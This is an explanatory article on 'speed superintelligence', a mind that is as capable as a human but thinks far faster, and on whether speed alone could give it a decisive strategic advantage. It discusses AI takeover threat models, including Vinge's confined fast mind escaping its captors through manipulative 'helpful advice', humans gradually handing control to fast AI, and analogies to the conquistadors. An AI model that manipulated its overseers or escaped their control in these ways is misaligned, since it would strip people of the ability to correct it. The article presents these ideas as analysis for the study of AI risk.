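# Speed superintelligence and strategic advantage

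## What speed superintelligence is and how it differs from the other two kinds

A speed superintelligence is a hypothetical system that can do all that a human mind can do, but much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as one of three forms that superintelligence might take. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a human brain that is detailed enough to behave much as the original does and runs on hardware faster than nerve tissue. Nobody has built one. The case interests people who study advanced artificial intelligence because it isolates the effect of speed. The fast mind has our talents and blind spots, and differs from us only in how much thinking it can do in a given time. People disagree about whether that difference alone would let it outmanoeuvre governments, companies and armies run by ordinary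 people.

### The three forms

Bostrom uses "much faster" to mean something like multiple orders of magnitude, or at least hundreds or thousands of times faster. His definition is not strict. A very fast system that could do everything a person does except dance a mazurka would still count, because he cares about the abilities that matter economically or strategically.

A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present cognitive system. Firms and universities are already collective intelligences, but they fall far short of that level. Bostrom's example is an imaginary planet, MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

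A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and far better at thinking. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than we do, but they have no complex language and only a very limited ability to make long-term plans. Something in the layout of the human brain makes the difference. A quality superintelligence would be smarter than us in roughly the way we are smarter than elephants and whales.

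*Superintelligence 5*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, gives an everyday example: a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

Bostrom distinguishes these three kinds of superintelligent mind from a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead over everyone else large enough to let the mind, or whoever commands it, take complete control of the world. If two rivals each owned a mind running at a thousand times human speed, both would have a speed superintelligence, but quite possibly neither would have a decisive strategic advantage.

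### Where the distinction came from

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described speed superintelligence before it had that name. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He imagined a person confined to a house, with a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. Vinge thought the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. A year for the prisoner would last about 32 seconds for the captors. He called this kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a sped-up human mind. He doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a human insight. He complained that much speculation about superintelligence focused on the weak kind, when the strong kind was the better guide to the future.

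In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one, from a speed explosion, in which each generation designs a faster one. The speed argument goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Eliezer Yudkowsky stated it compactly in 1996. Suppose engineers double computing speed every two years, and machines of human ability then take over the engineering. The first doubling still takes two years. The engineers then run twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so speed would pass every finite bound within four calendar years, though physical limits would stop the process well before that. This process makes the engineers faster without improving their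 thinking. Chalmers therefore treated the two explosions as logically independent, and stipulated that more speed with no other relevant change does not count as more intelligence.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asked whether speed superintelligence can be distinguished from quality superintelligence, and concluded that it depends on whose clock is used. Bostrom's book, published two years later, added collective superintelligence as a third kind.

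Current definitions of superintelligence tend to combine speed with other advantages. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin, Hutter and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists faster internal processing as one of six advantages of digital minds, alongside larger working memory and perfect copying. It sets the bar for superintelligence at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and does so perhaps ten times sooner. A group of 20,000 experts working 2,000 hours a year would put in 400 million hours over ten years. A single human mind running day and night for one year would need a speed-up factor (hours of human-equivalent thought per clock hour) of about 46,000 to think for as long. Even then, it would match the experts only in hours, and the comparison assumes that one mind's hours can stand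 in for those of many people.

### Fast components and fast thought

Many people take speedups of that size seriously because computer hardware is so much faster than neurons. Neurons fire at a peak rate of about 200 times a second, while the microprocessor in Bostrom's comparison runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second, at least 2.5 million times as fast.

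A brain made of transistors would not necessarily think ten million times faster than ours, as one of these ratios might suggest, because a firing neuron and a switching transistor do very different amounts of work. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a platform for simulating the whole human brain, gives round figures of a hundred billion neurons and a thousand trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, for an adult brain. That is ten thousand synapses per neuron, so each firing depends on thousands of inputs, and a computer needs many operations to reproduce it.

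How much faster than a person a digital mind could think is an open question. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a deliberately cautious estimate of 10,000 times. It assumes that a transistor switches a billion times a second, that a neuron fires a hundred times a second, and that carrying the information in each spike takes a thousand switches in sequence. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a point about what physics permits. They concede that there is no consensus on how many transistors it takes to simulate whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if the chain of unavoidable steps were much longer than a thousand.

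Existing brain simulations are far slower than this. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, spread over 14,012 graphics processors. It took 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity, a speed-up factor of 1/65, which is about 650 million times smaller than the naive ratio of ten million. The simulation was slow because each processor had to handle about six million neurons in turn, whereas the brain's neurons all work at once. The processors also had to keep in step, so the slowest one set the pace. According to *Digital Twin Brain*, the bottleneck is moving data in and out of memory and between machines, and the arithmetic contributes very little.

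Later work has mainly aimed at larger and more detailed simulations. A model of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to UEC (2025), one of the universities behind it. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that the model took about 32 seconds to simulate each second of mouse time. The simulation used 145,728 of Fugaku's nodes, according to *CerebroSim* (2026), which itself describes a simulator for a hundred trillion synapses. For a human brain in moderate detail, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that just holding the changing state of the neurons and synapses would take a cluster close in capability to Colossus, xAI's giant data centre.

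These results show that we can infer very little about a system's overall speed from the speed of its components. The only trustworthy way to get a speed-up factor is to time a whole system on work that people also do. The results don't set an upper limit on the speed of artificial thought, because neuroscientists build such models to reproduce biology, down to the separate branches of single neurons in the mouse model, and a mind might need very little of that detail. An AI system that doesn't copy neurons need not simulate any of it.

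Wilks (2019) raised the opposite objection in a Gresham College lecture, arguing that enough parallel hardware can always increase raw speed, and that speed as such is therefore hard to relate to any advance in a program's intelligence. This is true of tasks such as pattern matching, which can easily be split among processors, but less true of long chains of reasoning, where extra processors soon stop helping because every step needs the result of the last.

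### What a speed-up factor buys

If we assume a speedup factor and leave the engineering aside, the useful quantity is subjective time, which is time measured by how much thinking the mind does. At 50 times human speed, an eight-hour working day contains 400 hours of thought, or ten 40-hour weeks. The table shows the same calculation for larger factors, along with how much clock time the fast mind needs to do one person's eight-hour day of thinking.

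| Speed-up factor | Thought in 8 clock hours | In 40-hour weeks | Clock time for one 8-hour day of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 hours | 10 | 9.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 8,000 hours | 200 (about 4 working years) | 29 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 8,000,000 hours | 200,000 (about 4,000 working years) | 0.03 seconds |

A speedup of 50 falls short of Bostrom's "multiple orders of magnitude", but it is a useful example because it is easy to picture. A mind that fast would do ten working weeks of thinking in one working day. At a speedup of a million, Bostrom says, a mind would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. That is about right if the mind never rests, since eight million hours is 913 years, but it is too low by a factor of four if the work is counted in ordinary working years.

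A human-like mind might not keep working properly at the higher speedups because it would live through so much time. At a million times human speed, one week of outside time lasts about 19,000 years for the mind. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Bostrom is unsure that a human-like mind could stay sane through thousands of subjective years, and adds that a brain with a fixed number of neurons must at some point forget one thing for each new thing it learns. A designer could remove these limits, but the resulting mind would then differ from a human mind in more than speed.

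To such a mind, the outside world seems to move very slowly. Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed that watches a friend's dropped teacup fall for several hours, though a fall from one metre would last about 75 subjective minutes. Waiting a day for a reply would feel like 50 days at the lowest speed factor in the table and nearly three years at the middle one.

### Two readings of "faster but no better"

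People often describe a speed superintelligence as faster than us but no better, and the phrase has two meanings that lead to quite different expectations. Under both, the mind's judgment is the same as ours, if judgment means how good its decisions are given the same information and subjective time.

Suppose a committee and a mind of equal judgment that runs 50 times as fast both start work at nine in the morning on a decision due at five. On one reading of speed superintelligence, the fast mind gives the matter the same eight hours of thought as the committee and reaches a similar conclusion before ten past nine. On the other reading, it keeps thinking until five, by which time it has done 400 hours of thinking to the committee's eight. A person who has ten weeks to work on a problem will usually do better than the same person with a day, so the fast mind's decision may be much better than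 the committee's even though its judgment is no better.

Even on the first reading, a fast mind doesn't simply make the same decision sooner, because it may have less information when it decides. If it commits at ten past nine and an important letter arrives at noon, the committee will have read the letter before deciding and the fast mind will have acted without it. Thinking faster can't make the letter arrive sooner, so the fast mind has to choose between acting early and waiting to be better informed.

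Hutter examined this trade-off in general terms by asking what happens when an agent, its environment, or both speed up. If both speed up equally, their interaction doesn't change, and without an outside clock there is no effect at all. If only the environment speeds up, the agent receives more information for each action it takes, so its decisions are better informed but less thought through. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who suddenly start answering immediately. If only the agent speeds up, it receives less information for each action but has more time to think about what it has.

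From this he drew a distinction between performance per unit of real time and performance per unit of the agent's own subjective time. A faster agent makes more intelligent decisions when measured in real time. In its subjective time, the world around it has slowed down, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. Even if Chalmers stipulates that speed is not intelligence, an observer measuring in real time can still find the sped-up mind more intelligent than before. Someone who saw only its answers and when they arrived would struggle to tell great speed from great judgment, at least on problems where longer thought helps.

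Faster thinking helps only when more thought leads to better decisions. In noughts and crosses, a perfect strategy is easy to find, so a thousandfold speed-up would not improve a competent player's moves. Perfect play also exists in chess, but it takes too much computation to find, and more calculation keeps bringing a player closer to it. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. Hutter notes that in simple, well-defined settings some of these reach the best possible answer given unlimited computation, while in more realistic settings, usually those that involve learning, they level off short of it. What a fast mind gains by a deadline therefore depends on how much more hours of thought improve the relevant kind of decision, which the speed-up factor alone cannot tell us.

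The mind also can't have both benefits in full at once. Its 400 hours can cover fifty decisions with a working day's thought behind each, or one decision with ten working weeks behind it, so a party with many fronts to manage has to choose between them.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms of superintelligence by their direct and indirect reach. A system's direct reach is what it can do with the abilities it has. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do by first building a different kind of mind to do the job.

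Bostrom declines to rank the three kinds firmly by direct reach, which is sensible because a very fast mind might outdo a slightly better one. Other things equal, speed does best on long sequences of dependent steps, and a collective does best on work that divides into parts or gains from many points of view. He puts quality first "in some vague sense" because it might solve problems that the other two, for practical purposes, never would. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have produced Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. He thinks some strategic problems may be like that, with too many interlocking parts to solve piece by piece. He says a quality superintelligence could solve some of these and a speed superintelligence perhaps could, though the question is unsettled.

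Indirect reach, by contrast, is the same for all three, since each could in time develop the technology to create the others. A fast mind that lacked some insight could do the research needed to build a mind that had it. Bostrom points out that even present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided we can eventually build any superintelligence. The three forms could do it sooner than we could.

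A speed superintelligence made of software has a short path toward becoming a collective one, because it can copy itself and the copies can work together. Copies need computers to run on, though, and a machine fully occupied with running one mind at a thousand times human speed can't run a second at the same speed. Improving the quality of its thinking is a research problem of unknown difficulty. The mind has to solve it with the judgment it started with, and any experiment that depends on building or testing something physical takes as long as the equipment requires, however fast the mind thinks.

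## The view that faster thinking alone would be enough

Few writers claim that speed alone would let a mind take over the world. They usually describe machines that are also numerous and brilliant, so it is hard to tell how much of the danger comes from speed. Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* describes an alien civilization that thinks millions of times faster than people, who seem to it "very stupid and very slow". *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. They can take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours, so their speed is a much smaller multiplier than their number. Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that such a country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world".

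Four arguments support the view that speed alone would be enough: a fast mind could prepare better than its opponents, people would hand it their decisions, a big lead in one ability may suffice, and a fast mind could build better minds. A fair test of these arguments considers a single mind with ordinary human judgment and no copies, so that speed is its only advantage.

### Time to prepare between moves

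Opponents in political and military contests roughly take turns, even without formal rules. One side makes an offer, moves a fleet or files a lawsuit, and the other takes days or months to respond. The preparation argument assumes that a fast mind can use the time between moves, that more thought of ordinary human quality improves a plan, and that the mind has or can get the information it needs. If all three assumptions are true, the fast mind will have thought about every exchange for much longer than its opponent.

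If a foreign ministry needs a week to answer a proposal, a mind at 50 times human speed has 350 days of subjective time to prepare. It can draft a response to every answer the ministry might plausibly give, read everything the minister has published, learn the relevant treaty law from scratch, and argue the ministry's side against its own.

Vinge gives the purest form of the argument by imagining a prisoner whose captors think far more slowly than the prisoner does. The prisoner escapes by offering them "helpful advice" that incidentally leads to freedom. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their results. The escape requires only that the captors want advice and act on it, as anyone who builds such a machine in order to use it would.

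In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider the position of the slower side. If technology sped up tenfold and people didn't, they write, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The Cuban missile crisis, compressed by the same factor, would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been "filled with far more risks". His testimony supports the half of the preparation argument that says people decide badly when they are short of time, but it doesn't show how much the other side gains from having plenty of it.

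That gain depends on how fast the possibilities multiply. Suppose an opponent has five plausible replies at each exchange, and each line of play takes an hour to think through. Planning four exchanges ahead means examining 5⁴ = 625 lines, which would take a person more than 15 working weeks and a mind at 50 times human speed about half a day. Planning six exchanges ahead means examining 15,625 lines, which would take the fast mind 13 days. A speed-up factor of s adds log s / log 5 exchanges of foresight, or about 2.4 for a factor of 50 and 8.6 for a factor of a million. Real planners skip unpromising lines, but knowing which to skip takes judgment, and the fast mind's judgment is no better than a person's.

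Long periods of thought can also be wasted. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a fictional room where a person can live through a year while a day passes outside, and doubts that it would be much use for learning. Groups that isolate themselves fall into groupthink, pursue dead ends, or lack expertise they turn out to need. Gwern thinks isolating academics for a millennium would most likely be "a sheer waste of human capital". A fast mind with a library and an internet connection is in a better position than those academics, but it still gets news no sooner than anyone else.

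Even so, this argument comes closest of the four to relying on speed alone. It holds for a single mind that thinks no better than a person, provided someone on the other side is listening to it.

### Decisions drift to whoever need not wait

A fast mind doesn't have to outwit people who voluntarily give it their decisions. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, makes this case with an analogy in *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025). A human chief executive lives at one fiftieth of the speed of a rapidly expanding company. A year at the company is about a week for the executive, and nearly 17 days pass there while the executive sleeps for eight hours. Jack Clark of Anthropic, who retells the story in *Import AI 435*, stresses that nobody at the company means any harm. The staff find ways to work around the executive because they want the company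 to run in real time.

The analogy rests on two premises: waiting for the slow party costs something, and the fast party can usually make a tolerable decision without it. Suppose an employee can settle a question now or refer it upward. Let G be the amount by which the boss's answer would be better, in money, c the cost of each hour of delay at the company, t the hours the boss needs to answer, and s the speed gap. Asking is worthwhile only if

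G > c × s × t.

Suppose an employee has a question that would take the boss two hours to answer, and delay costs $1,000 an hour. If they work at the same speed, asking is worthwhile only if the boss's better judgment is worth more than $2,000. If the employee works 50 times faster, the same delay costs 50 times as much, so the boss's judgment has to be worth more than $100,000. Even a perfectly loyal employee will therefore stop asking questions where it is worth between $2,000 and $100,000, although the boss would have decided each of them better.

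The drift then reinforces itself. The company has changed by the time the boss's instructions arrive, so the staff have to interpret them. Somebody also has to summarize weeks of work in a page to keep the boss informed, and whoever writes that page determines much of what the boss will think to ask about. Each step is sensible at the time but hard to reverse.

Competition adds to the pressure to hand decisions to AI. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) imagines an executive whose rivals rely on AI aides and a commander whose enemy has AI-enhanced command and control. Both need the same help to keep up. The AI's advice is so consistently good that the human's part is eventually reduced to clicking "yes, go ahead". In *No One Works Here*, Paul Cheek (2026), a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, already advises businesses to intentionally take people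 out of the loop where machines can make better and faster decisions.

The delegation argument, too, can be made from speed alone. Aguirre says that speed combines with limits on information bandwidth and with diverging goals to make the executive's control tenuous, and the company's large staff adds the advantage of numbers. But suppose we replace the staff with one assistant at 50 times human speed. The boss now has 50 hours of work to oversee for each hour of their own. The head of a firm with 50,000 employees oversees a thousand times more, and Aguirre grants that a chief executive with the right people in place can still understand the big picture and make decisions. The boss loses control mainly because of latency (the delay between an event and the boss's response to it) rather than the volume of work, and this latency is just as great with one fast assistant as with a whole company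 of them.

The argument works best for routine decisions. If G is very large, as it is for starting a war or choosing a successor, the inequality implies that a loyal employee should wait even at a speed gap of 50. An organisation could keep a short list of such decisions for its slow members. But somebody has to recognise that a decision belongs on the list, and in an emergency c may also be very large.

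Advantages other than speed could produce the same drift. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists quality of thought, cheapness and speed as advantages that might each lead people to give up their decisions. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, predicts that human influence will gradually decline because machines become more competitive at almost everything, with no coordinated grab for power. The main counterargument, which AI Impacts also records, is that people do not generally become disempowered by owning software far superior to themselves, even when it makes many decisions for them. Spam filters and route planners are examples, but they make narrow decisions and their owners can easily replace them, whereas the staff in Aguirre's company decide how to run it.

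People could also lose control without anyone else gaining it. If every firm and ministry relied on its own fast assistant, people would have less say over events, but that would not put any single assistant in control of the others.

### One dimension may be enough

The sufficiency argument is more general than the previous two, which each describe a mechanism. It appeals to how little superiority past conquerors needed. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that strong superiority on just "one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage. Groups of people have repeatedly used relatively small leads in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups, though their brains did not differ significantly in size or architecture. Small intellectual advantages can also compound very quickly, and the likely advantages of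 machines do not look small. If a modest lead within one species has been enough, they reason, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster should have more than it needs.

Proponents of this view cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) develops the comparison most fully. Within a few years, Cortés in Mexico, Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque around the Indian Ocean each conquered large regions with small forces. They had a minuscule share of the world's resources and only somewhat better technology and cunning than their opponents. The argument challenges a simple model of takeover, described in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, in which an AI that starts in a laboratory with little money would need to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. No conquistador was that strong.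 Kokotajlo adds that a set of historical cases cannot prove anything about AI.

When an online reading group discussed decisive strategic advantage in Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one participant offered the Spanish conquests as a clear instance, since a few hundred men had defeated millions, twice. Others replied that the Spaniards had benefited from epidemics, had captured or killed enemy leaders, and had fought alongside large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo answered several years later that a machine could find allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the machine advises one faction on strategy and somehow ends up in charge. That is a fair answer about the rebels, but it doesn't address epidemics such as smallpox, which did much of the killing in the Americas. The conquistadors hadn't planned the epidemics, so these are no evidence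 of what a modest lead in cunning can achieve.

A more basic problem with using these cases as evidence about speed is that the Spaniards thought no faster than the Aztecs or the Incas. Their advantages were ships, steel, horses, immunity, and experience of earlier conquests. Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, thirteen years after Cortés had taken Moctezuma prisoner. The cases give decent support to the premise that a conqueror doesn't need overall superiority, but no support to the premise that speed of thought is the right kind of superiority to have.

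The claim that speed alone would give a strategic advantage needs its own defence, because some one-sided advantages give little power. Pocket calculators have been far better than any human at arithmetic for half a century, yet they have no strategic power. The best argument for speed is that it isn't confined to one task. A mind that does all its thinking faster is faster at law, engineering, persuasion and military planning, so a lead in speed looks more like a small lead in everything than a huge lead in one thing. The size of the lead in each activity depends on how much that activity gains from longer thought.

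Yudkowsky and Soares combine speed with numbers, coordination and talent. Their machines are geniuses that copy themselves, trade experiences and never sleep. Other versions of the argument barely mention speed. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026) attributes the danger to an agent that is better than people at planning, persuasion and coordination. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that machines with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the upper hand if they coordinated. That scenario may well be sound, but it depends on the machines' numbers. Of the four arguments, the one for sufficiency is weakened the most if the mind has only speed.

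### Turning speed into better minds

Someone could accept all these doubts and still expect a fast mind to win, because it could use its time to build minds that are better as well as faster. Vinge saw no reason why a greater-than-human intelligence would not create still more intelligent ones, in even less time. He quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who had predicted such an intelligence explosion in the 1960s.

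Good's argument starts from a machine that is already far cleverer than any person. A speed superintelligence starts at human level, so the conversion argument needs a further premise, that human-quality research, kept up for long enough, would lead to minds of better than human quality. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog, which might think for a thousand years and never reach a human insight, shows that long effort isn't always enough. Vinge allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, but the dog could hardly do the rewiring itself. The conversion argument assumes that human researchers, unlike the dog, can improve on their own kind of mind given time.

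That is a reasonable assumption. People built today's AI systems with ordinary human brains, and Amodei wrote in January 2026, in the same essay on the country of geniuses, that the current generation of AI might be only one to two years away from building the next by itself. Aguirre goes further, saying that a generally intelligent machine would "by definition" be better than us at designing improved versions of itself. If a machine's only advantage is speed, this is true only in the sense that it would finish the work sooner. In each hour of subjective time, it would be as good an AI researcher as a person, with the same false starts.

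A fast mind would also have to compete with the researchers already at work. Suppose that developing a better kind of mind takes 10,000 researcher-years of 2,000 hours each, so a field of 1,000 people would need ten years. The table shows how long a single fast mind would need if it worked day and night and every hour of research were equally productive.

| Speed-up factor | Ordinary researchers it equals | Time to do 10,000 researcher-years |
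|---|---|---|
| 50 | 219 | 46 years |
| 1,000 | 4,380 | 2.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 4.4 million | 20 hours |

At 50 times human speed, the mind would be a valuable addition to the field but would fall far short of outpacing it. At a thousand times, it would outpace the field comfortably. These figures assume that the work is all thinking, which overstates the mind's advantage because experiments also take time. They may understate it in another respect, because a single mind never has to explain its ideas to 999 colleagues. Either way, the conversion argument needs much larger speed-ups than the delegation argument does, unless the mind can also copy itself.

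MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will soon accelerate research because the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing, by their estimate, more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the two totals are of similar size, they argue, overall research effort will grow far faster than it does now. The AI total depends on how many systems are running and how good they are, as well as how fast each one thinks. They expect progress to be most explosive in fields such as mathematics and computer science, which can advance through reasoning and simulation.

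The view also assumes that the better mind would serve the purposes of the fast mind that built it. Aguirre questions a similar hope among AI companies, that each AI system will keep the next, more powerful one in line. In his analogy, a fern persuades a first-grader to look after it, the first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every step might seem to work, but General Motors will end up doing what the fern wants only to the extent that its executives, board and shareholders care about ferns. A fast mind with human judgment would face the same problem with its successor. It would have far more time than we have to think about the problem, but a sensible one might still decide not to build the successor.

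If the holders of a speed superintelligence do convert it into a quality superintelligence, that is the mind that goes on to dominate. Speed would have been their way to get there, which may be all they need from it.

### Why a head start is not yet a decisive strategic advantage

The most common reply is that planning faster is not enough to win. Andrew Critch's *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps* recommends slow-motion video to help people feel how slow they would seem to a fast machine. A reader objected that a machine that processes information ten million times faster than we do need not be ten million times more capable, because it may have to act through physical processes that take as long for it as for us. The reader wrote that anyone claiming a danger specific to fast minds should name a concrete attack that the difference in speed makes possible. Vinge's prisoner is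 a partial answer, since persuasion needs no machinery, but persuading one captor to release it would still leave it far from controlling the world.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that even a system that could talk people into granting it control would still have to get past institutional and technical chokepoints before the transfer was decisive. The paper also argues that compulsory delays constrain a very efficient agent disproportionately. A slow research team can keep working while it waits for a permit, so the wait may not hold it up at all. A fast mind finishes the work almost at once and then has to wait for the permit. This argument is weaker because people staff the chokepoints. If they also find waiting burdensome, they have a reason to delegate approvals to a machine.

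Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2014 reading group that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and that even then it would produce only a modest share of total output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. On the generous assumption that output rises in proportion to thinking speed, a 50-fold speed-up would make the team equal to one with a fifty-billion-dollar budget, which is the scale of a large company and far too small to dominate the world. Another participant objected that a project wouldn't need half the world's output if it could beat a few key armies or steal what others made. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world without serious repercussions. He did agree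 that a very fast change in capability could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

Aguirre, whose example of the slow executive makes one of the best cases for the power of speed, is sceptical that anyone could use such a machine to win. The winner of a race to build one would have to stop everybody else from building another. Of the possible means, he thinks military force and cyberattack lead to war, calls extraordinary persuasion magical thinking, and only jokes about having enough money to buy the other companies or even countries. Rival governments that saw the lead growing would have strong reason to steal the machine or destroy it. He predicts that the first to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

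## The views that speed adds no insight and that rivals would catch up

Sceptics about speed superintelligence make two separate claims. The first is that speed cannot supply an insight that a mind lacks. The second is that rivals would match a fast mind or hold out against it, whatever insights it had. Vinge leaned towards the first claim, doubting that faster thinking would become deeper thinking, but he did not accept the second, since he expected a confined fast mind to escape.

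The physicist David Deutsch comes close to the reverse position. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he argued that people, given enough speed and memory, can in principle reach any explanation that another kind of mind can. He added that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, the rest of us can use the same technology to think just as fast.

### The dog and the chimpanzee

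Vinge's dog, thinking at a thousand times normal speed, would live through a thousand years of "doggy living" in one year, but it would still have the kinds of thoughts that dogs already have. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, calls this the "fast thinking dog" argument and adds that a faster dog would still be unlikely to play chess. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust". Walsh, an AI researcher, expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he argued against the idea that their intelligence would then enter runaway exponential growth.

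In the chimpanzee version of the argument, a million years of thinking would not lead a chimpanzee to the theory of relativity. *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a common refrain in debates about AI safety. The chimpanzee example is harder to dismiss than the dog, because chimpanzees are closely related to us and in some respects think very well. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, notes that they have better working memory than people and can apparently beat us at some video games, including some set in complex mazes. They lack some other ability, which more time to think does not seem to provide.

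A little arithmetic shows what the argument has to establish. Suppose a mind has a constant chance p of reaching a certain insight in each subjective year. After n years, the chance that it has succeeded is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p, the chance of solving a problem in a year of work, is one in ten thousand. A person who works on it for 40 years has a 0.4% chance of solving it. A mind at 1,000 times human speed lives through 40,000 subjective years in the same period, and its chance is 98%. Holding p constant overstates the fast mind's chance, since anyone who has already tried the promising approaches has worse odds in later years. Speed can still make a very unlikely discovery nearly certain, but it doesn't help if p is zero. Vinge suggests that p is zero for a dog trying to reach a human insight.

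Walsh also argues that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and that it isn't clear a higher clock speed can replace them. That seems right about experience of the world, since thinking faster doesn't make events happen sooner, but it is less convincing about study. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI systems could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics discovered five years ago. That figure relies on running systems in parallel as well as on speed, but even a single mind at 50 times human speed could fit a 40-year career of reading into less than ten months.

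### Whether people have a ceiling too

The usual reply is that dogs and chimpanzees lack general reasoning, which a speed superintelligence has by definition. Vinding gives the most detailed account of what the animals lack. Humans have symbolic language, which lets them represent complex ideas and pass them on, and they improve on their ancestors' technology. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences, meaning that a species either has them or doesn't, and can go from having none to having some only once. A chimpanzee that can't put its ideas into words has little to build on later and might make no progress even in a million years, whereas a fast human mind could write its ideas down and build on them.

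Relativity is also an odd example of the limits of a human-level mind, because a human mind discovered it. *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* describes a thought experiment in which Einstein's brain is slowed so that the theory takes him 40 years instead of 10. If his brain instead ran at 50 times human speed, the ten years of work would take about ten weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that Einstein did not get to general relativity just by accumulating data, so extra thinking time might plausibly help with this kind of work.

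So the analogy applies to a speed superintelligence only if there are also ideas that people could never understand, however much time they had. The astronomer Martin Rees thinks there may be. As Deutsch reports his view, we can comprehend quantum mechanics and apes can't, and other beings may comprehend something beyond it that we never could, even with extra hardware attached to our brains. Deutsch replies that the brain is a universal computer, able to run any program, so its only hardware limits are speed and memory. If understanding some idea required a special part of the brain, that part would also be doing a computation, and an artificial device could do the same one.

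This answer has two problems. First, in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, a critic points out that a truly universal computer has infinite memory and accepts any program, while people have finite memories and can't wipe and reload their brains. Innate structures may constrain what we can think, and a theory too big for us to entertain is as far out of reach as one of the wrong kind. Second, Deutsch's argument requires removing the limits on both speed and memory, and a speed superintelligence has removed only the limit on speed. It can write things down, as we do, but notes may not be enough if understanding a theory means holding a thousand interacting parts in mind at once.

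Nobody has settled whether human brains are universal, partly because nobody has defined universality well. *Are Human Brains Universal?* proposes that a brain is universal if it can eventually learn any natural, real-world set of problems that another agent can learn, but concedes that this definition isn't rigorous. The biology is also in dispute. *Toward the quantification of cognition* (2020) defends the thesis that people differ qualitatively from other primates, though it notes that reasoning, war, culture, deception and tool use have all been considered uniquely human at some time. Science Friday's *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?* doubts that any abrupt change took place after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If humans and chimpanzees differ only in degree, the reply to the chimpanzee argument is somewhat weaker, because it assumes that humans crossed a threshold that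 chimpanzees didn't.

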